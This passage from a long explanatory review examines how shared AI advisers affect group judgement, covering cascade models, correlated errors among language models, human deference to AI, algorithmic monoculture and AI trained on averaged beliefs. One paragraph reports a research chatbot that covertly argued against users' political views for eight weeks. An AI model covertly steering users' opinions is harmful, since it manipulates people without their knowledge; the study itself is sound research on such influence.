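Participants varied around this average. About 20% gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression, and so would follow it even when judging first. About 46% clearly favoured their own impression, and the rest were hard to classify. The AI still influenced the groups' judgements. When it was wrong, most final judgements in the AI conditions were wrong too, while accuracy without AI stayed at about 54%. This is one experiment in which participants' own impressions were barely better than chance, so the exact weights may not apply to doctors reading blood tests.

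If doctors relied on their own tests as much as the urn participants did, they would defer to an assistant only if it was right at least about 78% of the time, instead of 70%. That reluctance would make individual doctors somewhat less accurate, but it would help the group, because in this model everyone is worse off when all doctors defer to an assistant in that range.

### When nobody knows who used the AI

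In practice, people can seldom tell whether a colleague's decision came from an assistant. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) models this uncertainty. Each person who arrives is an AI user with probability s (Wang writes λ) and is otherwise independent. All AI users see the same signal, which is drawn once and is right with probability q_A. Each independent person sees a separately drawn private signal that is right with probability q. Everyone knows these three probabilities and sees all earlier actions, but nobody can see who used the AI.

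AI users in this model have no private signal. They are like doctors who ask the assistant instead of ordering a blood test, so some evidence is missing from the start. Observers have to track four possibilities, since the drug may be harmful or safe and the AI may have said either. AI users can interpret the record better than others because they know the AI's answer.

When people share an AI adviser, their actions match more often because some of them repeat the same advice, and this speeds up herding. But rational observers know that a run of matching actions may be repetition, so they discount it and give more weight to their own signals. For example, suppose that half the doctors use the same assistant, which is as accurate as a blood test, at 70%. The chance that the first two decisions match rises from 58% to 68.5%, while the probability that a matching pair is right falls from 84.5%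 to about 79%. A third doctor whose own test disagrees should still follow the pair, so in this case the discount is too small to prevent a cascade.

**Weak AI (q_A below q).** Suppose the first doctor keeps prescribing. A second doctor who is independent and has a contrary test should trust the test, because the first decision may have come from the less reliable AI. A second doctor who uses the AI will copy the first decision whatever the AI answered. If it answered "harmful", the first doctor can't have been following it and must have had a reassuring blood test, which is better evidence than the AI. If it answered "safe", the AI user agrees with the first doctor anyway. AI users' decisions therefore add no evidence, although they appear to, and the AI's answer never becomes public.

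Whether AI use makes a wrong cascade more likely depends on what people do when they are indifferent. If they follow their own signals, any share of AI users raises the chance of a wrong cascade above the 15.5% in the model without AI. If they toss a coin, the chance without AI is 24.7%, and a small share of AI users lowers it because the discount gives people who would have tossed a coin a reason to use their own signals. Once more than half of people use the AI, repetition outweighs this effect and the chance rises above 24.7%.

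**Strong AI (q_A above 0.845).** Every independent doctor now copies the first decision, whatever their own test shows, because it may have come from an AI that is more accurate than a blood test. Only an AI user would decide differently. If the AI contradicts the first decision, the first AI user to arrive therefore reveals the AI's answer to everyone by following it. The next independent doctor weighs that answer against their own test and the blood test behind the first decision. The AI's answer outweighs both tests together if its odds exceed (0.7/0.3)², which happens when q_A is above 0.845, so everyone follows the AI from then on.

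The chance of a wrong cascade is therefore 1 − q_A, regardless of how good the private signals are or how many doctors use the AI. If only one doctor in a hundred used it, the AI's answer would take longer to emerge but would still decide the outcome. Since q_A is above 0.845, the chance of error is below 15.5%, so cascades with strong AI are wrong less often than cascades without AI under either tie rule. The error is still well above the efficient benchmark, where it approaches zero as more doctors pool their signals.

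**Intermediate AI (q_A between q and 0.845).** The first decision again silences the independent doctors until an AI user dissents. But the AI's answer is now too weak to settle the matter, so once it is public, the independent doctors go back to using their tests. In this range a more accurate AI can make the group less accurate. Wang's example uses q = 0.7 and s = 0.1, and the error jumps upward twice as the AI improves. Working through the model at those values gives these figures:

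| Accuracy of the AI (q_A) | Chance of a wrong cascade |
|---|---|
| just above 70% | 18.4% |
| just below 73.4% | 16.8% |
| just above 73.4% | 19.7% |
| 80% | 15.6% |
| just below 84.5% | 11.7% |
| just above 84.5% | 15.5% |
| 88.3% | 11.7% |
| 95% | 5.0% |

The first jump comes from cases in which the AI contradicts the first doctor. Once an AI user has revealed the AI's answer, the two pieces of evidence nearly cancel. If the AI is right less than 73.4% of the time, two more decisions must agree with it to start a cascade in its favour. Above that accuracy, one is enough. Crossing this threshold raises the chance that the group adopts the AI's answer in these cases from 83% to only 88% when the AI is right, but from 21% to 45% when it is wrong. The AI's accuracy has to rise another 4.7 percentage points to make up for the loss. The second jump, at 84.5%, occurs because the independent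 doctors stop correcting the AI altogether, and making up for that loss takes a further 3.8 points.

Wang concludes that regulating AI by its accuracy alone is unlikely to work. The example supports this, but the size of the problem depends on how doctors would break ties without AI. If they follow their own signals, the error without AI is 15.5%, and an AI that a tenth of doctors use makes the group worse off until it is right about 80% of the time. If they flip a coin, the error without AI is 24.7%, and the AI reduces it at every accuracy in the table. If they break ties as people did in the experiments by Goeree and colleagues, the error without AI is 18.9%, and an AI that is right 70% to 75% of the time makes little difference.

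The jumps are probably sharper than they would be in a real profession. They occur because all private signals are equally strong, so every independent doctor changes behaviour at the same accuracy. If some tests were stronger than others, doctors would stop using them at different points and the curve would be smoother. The model also relies on everyone understanding that a lone dissenter must have used the AI. In the long urn experiments, about one in six people who broke a cascade had a private signal that agreed with it, so real observers have reason to take a single dissent less seriously.

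### What the model holds fixed

Wang's AI gives one answer and never changes it. A real developer might retrain the assistant on the doctors' decisions, so its next answer would depend partly on the herd that its first answer helped create.

The share of AI users is also fixed, although in practice people choose their advisers. In Wang's example, if a tenth of doctors use an AI that is right 75% of the time, the chance of a wrong cascade is about 19%. The first doctor would do better to ask the AI than to order a test that is right 70% of the time. But if every doctor asked the AI, they would all act on the same answer, and the chance of error would rise to 25%.

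Finally, Wang's model has only one AI, which gives all its users the same signal. Wang lists competing systems and imperfectly correlated answers as topics for later work. In simulations by Lu and colleagues, giving each user an independent AI prediction made groups much more accurate. Doctors who use different assistants would gain as much only if those assistants made different mistakes.

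## How much AI systems err together, and how much people follow them

A mistake that several assistants share does harm only if doctors follow it. Researchers have measured both how closely the errors of different systems match and how much weight people give to AI answers.

### Do different systems make different mistakes?

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which come from three competing companies, to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The outcomes were already known. Spiro defined a model's error as its probability of "yes" minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. The formula for the effective number of judgements then gives

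3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.18.

Asking all three models is therefore worth little more than asking one. Spiro says the three are worth about 1.3 independent models, but the formula gives that value only for an unlimited number of such models. Spiro also cites research that puts the correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three people are worth about 2.1 independent forecasters.

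Part of the 0.77 comes from the questions. If all three models always answered 50%, their errors would match perfectly, because all three would be off by the same amount on every question. The models also had only each question's title and background, so they all lacked the same news. But the Metaculus crowd's mean squared error was about half that of the best model, so better-informed forecasters could have avoided much of the error.

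*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoids the first problem by taking multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counting how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. Some wrong options are probably more tempting to people as well, so these matches don't have to reflect a flaw peculiar to AI.

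Spiro's three models were old by 2026. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and recorded which questions each got right. The mean error correlation was 0.46 on a mixture of mostly easy benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder one. Results from two other papers fall between Chen's figures and Spiro's. *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers 17 models that answer questions about images, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates. The table applies the formula to each result.

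| Models and task | Error correlation | Three models are worth | Any number is worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, forecasts | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Small language models, numerical estimates | 0.59 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Image models from different families | 0.53 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 15 newer models, mostly easy questions | 0.46 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| The same 15 models, harder questions | 0.38 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

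The tasks and measures differ too much for the table to show whether newer models' errors are less correlated. But in every row, even a very large panel of models is equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model is wrong at once. Chen gave 67 models 330 competition mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17, or 5.2%. The pairwise correlations predict about 2.3%. No vote can recover the right answer to a problem that every model gets wrong. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a shared failure.

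A majority vote among AI models can be wrong even when some of the models answer correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

### More accurate copies, nearly the same blind spots

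Many doctors use the same assistant, so it also matters how often copies of one model err together. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, had models read the openings of 250 games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and infer which of two conventions each player used for giving hints. When the opening held some evidence about a player, GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time. But three copies were all wrong 16% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and still 9% with Claude Opus 5.5. If the copies had erred independently, those rates would have been 3.4% and 0.15%.

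Beaumaster and Schrater also ask how many independent readers, each as accurate as one copy of a model, would all be wrong as often as three copies of that model all are. The answer was 1.64 for GPT-5.4-mini and 1.11 for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5, the better model, avoided most of the errors that varied from copy to copy but still made those that every copy made. Letting it reason for much longer barely changed the figure, to 1.10. Teams of three different models were equivalent to about 1.5 to 1.6 independent readers, because mixing models removes the mistakes that only one model makes but not those caused by hard cases.

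People also find the same cases hard. In data on 6,608 human forecasters, Beaumaster and Schrater found that groups of three were all wrong 2.7 times as often as equally accurate, independent forecasters would have been. Forecasters with the same training shared no more errors than those with different training. But pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were both wrong 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. The forecasters may not have joined teams at random, so this doesn't prove that seeing each other's forecasts caused the additional shared errors.

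Adding a model that errs differently can improve a combined forecast more than adding a slightly better one. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested five models on 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a model trained specially for forecasting differed more. The team then tried every combination of five forecasts with at most three from any one model. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but removing it hurt the best combination more than removing any other member. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could largely replace each other. The test was small and had no error bars, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the sizes of the differences.

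### What agreement between assistants is worth

When AI assistants tend to make the same errors, they agree more often, but a doctor who consults several of them has less reason to be reassured by their agreement. Suppose the doctor asks three assistants, each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree in 73% of cases, and a unanimous answer is wrong only 0.14% of the time. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.46, because in 46% of cases something leads all three to the same answer, right or wrong, they agree in 85% of cases, and a unanimous answer is wrong 5.4% of the time, about forty times as often.

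Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how much disagreement a user should expect from good, independent advisers. They count a panel as split when at least two advisers take each side. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is practically certain to be right, yet the panel splits 61% of the time. If a panel splits less often than its members' accuracy and the difficulty of the questions would predict, its members probably share errors.

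As a panel grows, both a correct majority and a visible split become almost certain. Which does so faster depends on p, each adviser's chance of being right. For large panels, each added adviser multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by about 2√(p(1 − p)) and the chance of near-unanimity by about p. These factors are equal at p = 0.8. When p is below 0.8, splits eventually become more common than correct majorities. At p = 0.7, this happens at 14 advisers. A user who gives up whenever the advisers disagree would therefore discard many correct majorities.

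Shared errors make some kinds of decision less reliable and others more reliable. Beaumaster and Schrater compare two cases in which each of two people is wrong 20% of the time. If one correct judgement is enough, the decision fails only when both people are wrong, which happens 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones. If both must be right, the decision fails 36% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones. Spotting a rare side effect is closer to the first case, because one doctor's well-documented report can alert the rest.

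### Why everyone may choose the same system

Even organisations that know about shared errors may have reason to use the same system. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that would give both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

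If the algorithm were only as accurate as a human evaluator, the firm that hires second would prefer its own evaluator's ranking, because it would get an independent evaluation of the remaining candidates instead of the second name on its rival's list. At some higher level of accuracy, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with either ranking. If both firms use the algorithm at that level, each earns what it would earn by using a human evaluator against a rival with the algorithm. That is less than each would earn if both used human evaluators, because a better-informed rival takes better candidates. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate still, each firm does best to use it whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did.

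Economists call this *algorithmic monoculture*. As in the doctors' problem, each user does best by choosing the better adviser, but the group ends up worse off. The loss here, however, depends on firms competing for the same candidates, and doctors don't compete for correct diagnoses. The loss may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a bound on it for a hiring market with advice and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets.

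Particular people can lose out even when the average looks fine. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and careful human recruiters would also have agreed to reject them.

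### How much people follow AI advice

In the news-story experiment that Lu and colleagues reanalysed, participants gave the AI's judgement about 3.5 times as much weight as another participant's. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) found a similar ratio with a different task. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. They switched their answer 32.7% of the time when an AI then disagreed with them, compared with 11.3% when another person did.

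Much of this difference came from the label. The switching rate was 16.8% when participants were told that the AI's answers came from a person, and 31.8% when they were told that a person's answers came from an AI.

The AI in this experiment was an image classifier trained on earlier participants' answers. Those participants had called 53% of the sets of faces sad, although exactly half were. The classifier called 65% of them sad. It exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. When the faces are a poor guide to the answer, a model can improve its predictions by leaning towards the more common answer. The researchers confirmed this by training the classifier on random answers with the same small bias towards sad, and it then called every set sad. When trained on answers that were correct apart from that bias, it reproduced the bias without enlarging it.

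New participants who worked with the biased classifier gradually picked up its bias. They gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and by the last block of trials they called 61% of the sets sad, up from 50% beforehand. Participants who worked with other people didn't drift this way. In a separate task about moving dots, an accurate algorithm made people's own estimates more accurate, so people can learn skill from an AI as well as bias.

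AI advice also changes whether people answer at all. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, which their AI nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could ask it. In another, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while people's confidence more than doubled. Small payments for right answers and penalties for wrong ones led people to ask the AI slightly less often and raised the share of correct answers to 17%.

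The researchers picked questions that the AI would fail, so these figures don't show how much harm advice does on average. They still matter for pooling, because everyone who copies an error adds a vote to the same wrong side, whereas a blank answer leaves a vote unaffected.

People seem to follow an AI much less when it raises a subject they didn't ask about. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot the researchers had built. For some, it covertly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point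 shift could easily be chance.

The covert effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned the subject. Doctors who consult an assistant ask about the decision they need to make, so their situation is closer to the open conversation, although a diagnosis differs from a view about policy. The experiment also pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions, whereas a factual error in an assistant pushes everyone the same way.

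Spiro looked for AI influence outside the laboratory, in Metaculus forecasts on 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first from February 2023 onwards. The crowd tended to move towards both the AI models' forecasts and the truth. After accounting for the movement towards the truth, Spiro estimated that AI influence moved the crowd only 2.3% of the distance to the AI forecast, an effect that was not statistically significant.

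This is weak evidence that forecasters ignored AI. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and its confidence interval extends to a pull of 7.3%. It covers only the first months after the launch, and the AI forecasts came from models that did not exist at the time. Metaculus forecasters were far more accurate than those models and so had little reason to defer to them.

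### When advice makes a group's errors less alike

A shared adviser can also correct mistakes that people already share. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital, in which 576 medical trainees learned to recognise lung cancer on CT scans. In the first, 336 trainees each judged 30 scans, half of which showed cancer. The AI judged 25 of the 30 correctly. Trainees had its help only while judging the scans, only in a training workshop beforehand, at both stages, or at neither.

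The researchers then formed every possible three-person committee within each group and compared how well its majority vote did with how well it would have done if the members' errors had been independent.

| AI help | One trainee | Committee of three | Committee if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| In training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| During the task only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
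| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Voting achieved about a third of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed when trainees worked without AI, and about three quarters when they had AI during the task. With AI during the task, trainees were individually more accurate and their remaining errors overlapped less. Trainees who had AI help only during training were also more accurate individually, but voting then achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement, perhaps because they had all learned to read scans from the same annotated examples.

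Trainees who had the AI's help only during the task went along with it on 77% of the scans it got right but only a third of those it got wrong, so they weren't simply copying it. Unlike the people answering film questions from memory, they could check the advice against the evidence in front of them.

The published figures imply that AI help only during the task cut false alarms from 43% of healthy scans to 20%, but raised the share of cancers that trainees missed from 21% to 29%. In correcting trainees' shared tendency to see cancer where there was none, the AI made them too ready to call a scan harmless. Trainees who had AI help in both phases missed no more cancers than those without AI.

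In the second experiment, some trainees judged 15 scans with the AI's help and then another 15 alone. They had learned something from the AI that they could use without it. On the second 15 scans, they were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had the AI's help, and their errors still overlapped less.

Whether an adviser removes shared errors or adds them depends on which questions it gets wrong. Suppose that a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time on most questions, but that one question in five is misleading, and on those each doctor is right only 30% of the time. Each doctor is then right 70% of the time overall, and the majority of a large group is wrong on every misleading question. Now suppose that all the doctors get an assistant that is right on 80% of questions, and that each doctor adopts its answer a third of the time, whatever the question.

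| Where the assistant errs | One doctor | Majority of a large group |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 70% | 80% |
| On questions that doctors usually get right | 73% | 100% |
| On the questions that mislead doctors | 73% | 80% |

The two assistants are equally accurate and help each doctor equally. But if the assistant is right on the questions that mislead doctors, its advice raises their accuracy on those questions to just above one half, and the majority becomes right. On the questions where the assistant is wrong, enough doctors still trust their own judgement to keep the majority right. If the assistant errs on the same questions as doctors, the majority is still wrong on those questions, and by a larger margin.

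The benefit also depends on doctors deferring only some of the time. If they adopted the assistant's answers half the time instead of a third, the majority would be wrong when the assistant was, and the group would be right only 80% of the time with either assistant. Doctors who could tell good advice from bad, as the trainees partly could, would be able to defer more often before losing the benefit.

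An assistant's training affects how likely it is to share people's mistakes. The lung-cancer system learned from more than 40,000 patients whose diagnoses had been confirmed by examining tissue, so it could learn to recognise cancers that doctors tend to misjudge. A language model learns largely from what people have written, including their mistakes. Across five subject areas, Spiro found that the models tended to overestimate the same kinds of events as Metaculus forecasters had before ChatGPT was released, with a correlation of 0.87. Five areas are too few to be sure of the pattern. If the pattern holds more widely, people who ask a language model for a second opinion will often hear their own profession's mistakes repeated.

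## Learning by averaging when an AI is trained on the averages

Wang's model leaves out retraining. Economists studying an AI that keeps learning from its own users have used a simpler account of learning than the cascade models do. In this account, people tell each other their estimates and average what they hear, without trying to work out what lies behind each other's decisions.

### DeGroot's rule

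The statistician Morris DeGroot introduced the rule in 1974. Wolitzky (2022), in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, summarises it: in each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own opinion and their neighbours', and the weights never change. In symbols,

p(t+1) = Tp(t)

Here p(t) lists everyone's estimates in round t, and T is a table whose entry T_ij is the weight that person i gives to person j. The weights each person gives add up to 1.

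Suppose three doctors want to know how many patients in every thousand suffer a liver injury from the drug. From their own patients, Amir estimates 2, Beth 4 and Carl 9. In each round, Beth and Carl each give half the weight to their own estimate and half to Amir's, while Amir gives half to his own and a quarter to each of theirs. After one round their estimates are 4.25, 3 and 5.5, and after two rounds 4.25, 3.63 and 4.88. All three estimates converge to 4.25, although the original estimates average 5.

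The consensus is a weighted average of the original estimates, and a person's weight in it is their *influence*. Amir's influence is one half, and Beth and Carl have a quarter each. People gain influence when influential people listen to them. Amir gets half of his own influence, half of Beth's and half of Carl's, which add up to one half.

DeGroot's doctors count their own estimates more than once, a mistake that a careful reasoner would avoid. When Beth hears Amir's estimate in the second round, it already includes her own earlier estimate, which she then averages in again. The estimates also don't include a measure of confidence, so the averaging rule can't represent people growing surer each time the same finding comes back to them.

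### When a crowd that averages finds the truth

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked when a crowd that learns by averaging gets the right answer. They assume that each person's first estimate is the truth plus independent noise that averages out to zero. The consensus then approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks to zero. If one person's influence stays large, that person's private error continues to have a large effect on the consensus.

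Suppose thousands more doctors join the three, and each of them splits their attention equally between themselves and Amir. If Amir keeps half his attention for himself and spreads the rest over the others, his influence remains one half, so the profession's belief depends as much on his few patients as on all the other doctors' patients combined.

When all links run both ways and people weight their neighbours equally, a person's influence is their share of all the links. In other networks, Golub and Jackson show that a small group can do the same damage as Amir if everyone gives it some lasting attention, even indirectly, and the group doesn't have to be anyone's only source. They also find that how fast a crowd reaches agreement is unrelated to how accurate the agreement is.

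This result is more hopeful than those of the cascade models, because naive people can pool a great deal of evidence if attention is spread widely. But it depends on everyone speaking in every round. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) derives a similar condition for naive people who act one after another, and finds that in most natural networks the order in which they act is enough to give some of them too much influence.

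### Adding an AI to the network

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an *AI aggregator* to DeGroot's network, meaning a model that learns from people's beliefs and whose output people then use. In round t, the training data have the average

m(t) = α₁p₁(t) + α₂p₂(t) + … + αₙpₙ(t)

The *training weights* α add up to 1. They show how much each person's beliefs count in the data, which may depend on how much that person writes or how visible the writing is. The AI then updates its output a:

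a(t+1) = ρa(t) + (1 − ρ)m(t)

The *persistence* ρ is the weight it keeps on its own past output, so a low value means fast updating. Meanwhile person i gives the AI's output a weight βᵢ, called *reliance*, and the rest to other people:

pᵢ(t+1) = (1 − βᵢ) × (weighted average of neighbours' beliefs) + βᵢa(t)

The AI has no evidence of its own. Its first output is the weighted average of people's original beliefs, and people first use it one round later, after they have talked to each other once.

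Everyone, including the AI, again converges to one belief. Acemoglu and colleagues measure the *learning gap*, the distance between that belief and the efficient benchmark, which here is the plain average of all the private signals. They also derive an exact formula for the consensus:

p** = (α + zT)p(0) / (1 + sum of z), where z = (1 − ρ)α(I − (I − B)T)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix, and the diagonal entries of B are each person's reliance on the AI. αp(0) is the AI's first output, and Tp(0) lists what people believed after talking once. The consensus is a weighted average of these, so it draws entirely on beliefs that people held before anyone used the AI. The AI changes only how much each person's belief counts.

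When everyone has the same reliance β, the weight on the AI's first output is

β / (β + 1 − ρ)

If β is 0.3, this weight is 75% at a persistence of 0.9, 37.5% at 0.5 and 25% at 0.1. Whatever the pattern of reliance, persistence affects the final consensus only by changing this weight. Slow updating therefore affects the consensus by keeping the AI's first output in circulation for longer.

The formula also shows that a model everyone consults can satisfy Golub and Jackson's condition if its training weights are spread thinly over many people. But if one source keeps a tenth of the training weight however large the profession grows, then at a reliance of 0.3 and a persistence of 0.9 its influence never falls below 7.5%, and averaging never eliminates its errors.

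### Two groups of doctors

Acemoglu and colleagues apply the model to a majority and a minority whose members talk mostly among themselves (homophily). Suppose there are 200 city doctors and 100 rural ones. Two doctors have a 5% chance of being linked if they are from the same group and a 1% chance if they are from different groups. A typical city doctor has about eleven links, ten of them to other city doctors, while a rural doctor has about seven. City doctors hold 2,200 of the 2,900 link ends, so they have 75.9% of the influence, although they make up only two thirds of the profession.

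Now suppose the city doctors' patients suggest 1 injury per thousand and the rural doctors' patients suggest none. The efficient benchmark is 0.667. Without AI, the doctors settle on 0.759, so the learning gap is 0.092.

Suppose next that everyone gives an AI a reliance of 0.3 and that its training weights are proportional, with two thirds on the city doctors. Its first output is then 0.667, which is exactly right. At a persistence of 0.5, this output makes up 37.5% of the consensus. The other 62.5% comes from the doctors' first round of talk, with a value of 0.728 because city views have begun to dominate. The consensus is 0.705, so the AI cuts the gap from 0.092 to 0.038.

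The results change when the two groups rely on the AI to different degrees. The table gives the learning gap with proportional training weights.

| Reliance of city and rural doctors | Persistence 0.9 | Persistence 0.5 | Persistence 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.038 | 0.046 |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.044 | 0.089 | 0.101 |

When both groups rely on the AI equally, proportional weights help however fast the AI updates, but they help more when it updates slowly. They work almost perfectly if the city doctors are the heavy users. But if the rural doctors are the heavy users, a fast-updating AI leaves the profession further from the benchmark than no AI would. Rural doctors who give half their attention to the AI pass on less of what their own group found. City doctors keep repeating their own view to each other, and the AI learns from the result.

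Biased training data can do more harm than fast updating. With equal reliance of 0.3, a persistence of 0.5 and 90% of the training weight on the city doctors, the consensus is 0.841. The gap is 0.174, nearly twice the gap without AI.

These gaps are fractions of the difference between the groups, so how much they matter depends on how much the groups differ. The model assumes private signals are unbiased and independent. In that case, groups of 100 and 200 doctors would usually have similar averages, and giving one group too much weight would add little error. Without AI, the 300 doctors' consensus would be as precise as a fair average of about 289 doctors. Even with the AI that takes 90% of its data from the city, it would be as precise as a fair average of about 264.

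The loss is serious only if something shifts a whole group's estimates, such as a laboratory that all the rural clinics share or patients who react differently. But then a plain average of all doctors may not be the right target. If the doctors within each group share a laboratory error, the best estimate would weight the groups more equally than a plain average does. If the patients differ, each group needs its own estimate.

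### Weights that work when nobody knows the network

A developer who knew the network and how much each person relies on the AI could always find training weights that help. In practice, developers know neither exactly, so Acemoglu and colleagues look for *robust* improvement. A training weight is robust if it brings the consensus closer to the benchmark than it would be without AI, for every degree of homophily in a given range and every combination of reliance in the two groups, from almost none to almost total.

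The main theorem states that some range of training weights gives robust improvement if the AI's persistence is above a threshold, meaning that it updates slowly enough. If the AI updates faster than that, no range does, however narrow. The proof shows that the threshold is at least one half.

The theorem also assumes that the range of possible networks includes extremely divided ones. If the majority is twice as large as the minority, links within a group must be more than four times as likely as links across groups in every network in the range, and more than 40 times as likely in the most divided one. Acemoglu and colleagues note that these bounds are sufficient but not necessary for the result.

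The conflict also appears in the example with 300 doctors, where links within a group are five times as likely and only reliance is unknown. At a persistence of 0.5, if the city doctors almost ignore the AI, their views keep circulating at full strength, and the AI helps only if they supply less than 54% of its training weight. If the city doctors rely on it almost completely while rural doctors almost ignore it, the AI helps only if the city's share is above 61%, so no share works in both cases. At a persistence of 0.9, the two limits are 69% and 58%, so any share between them always helps, including the proportional one. Such robust weights first appear at a persistence of about 0.69.

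The test is hard to pass because it covers every extreme of reliance. If the developer learned that reliance was between 0.2 and 0.4 in both groups, any share from 45% to 71% would improve the consensus, even at a persistence of 0.1. So in this example, measuring how much different people rely on an AI can make fast updating safe.

Acemoglu and colleagues compare the failure under fast updating to *model collapse*, in which a model trained repeatedly on model output loses variety and accuracy. The resemblance is loose, because under fast updating every doctor's signal still counts in the consensus, though with the wrong weight. In model collapse, rare findings disappear from the data, as they did in the experiment with radiology reports.

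### Over-representing either group

Cities, large hospitals and speakers of major languages probably supply more than their share of training text. Acemoglu and colleagues find that when both groups rely on the AI equally, it always makes the consensus worse than no AI would once the majority's share of the training text exceeds k²/(k² + 1), where k is how many times larger the majority is than the minority. In the example, that limit is 80%. Above it, the harm keeps growing as the groups become more divided.

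The limit arises because, without AI, the city doctors' influence ranges from 67% when the groups mix freely to almost 80% when they hardly mix. An AI trained with more than 80% of the weight on the city doctors therefore pushes the consensus further towards the city in every network.

Training can instead favour the minority, with rural doctors supplying more than half of the training weight. If reliance is low, the AI then helps when the groups are moderately divided, but does harm when they mix well or are very divided. The next table shows the learning gap for a reliance of 0.1 and a persistence of 0.5, with a column for each share of training weight on the city doctors.

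| How much likelier links are within a group | No AI | 90% city | 67% city | 40% city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 0.013 | 0.052 | 0.011 | 0.035 |
| 2 times | 0.048 | 0.085 | 0.038 | 0.016 |
| 5 times | 0.092 | 0.132 | 0.066 | 0.010 |
| 20 times | 0.122 | 0.181 | 0.057 | 0.083 |
| 50 times | 0.129 | 0.204 | 0.036 | 0.156 |

When the groups mix well, city doctors have hardly any extra influence to correct, so an AI weighted towards rural doctors overcorrects. When the groups are moderately divided, the same weighting roughly cancels the city doctors' advantage. When the groups rarely talk, the AI becomes the main channel between them and the consensus moves towards its training weights, so a share of 40% is too low.

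The right correction also depends on how much people use the AI. When reliance is 0.3 instead of 0.1, and links are five times as likely within groups, a 40% share gives a gap of 0.117, which is worse than with no AI. A developer who tuned the weights when few doctors used the system would have to retune them as use spread.

Proportional weights help in every row of these examples, though they are never the best choice when the groups are moderately divided. They always help when the groups rely on the AI equally, because the consensus then lies between the training weight and the city's influence without AI. They are weak when the minority uses the AI much more than the majority, as in the earlier table.

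### One AI for every subject, or one for each

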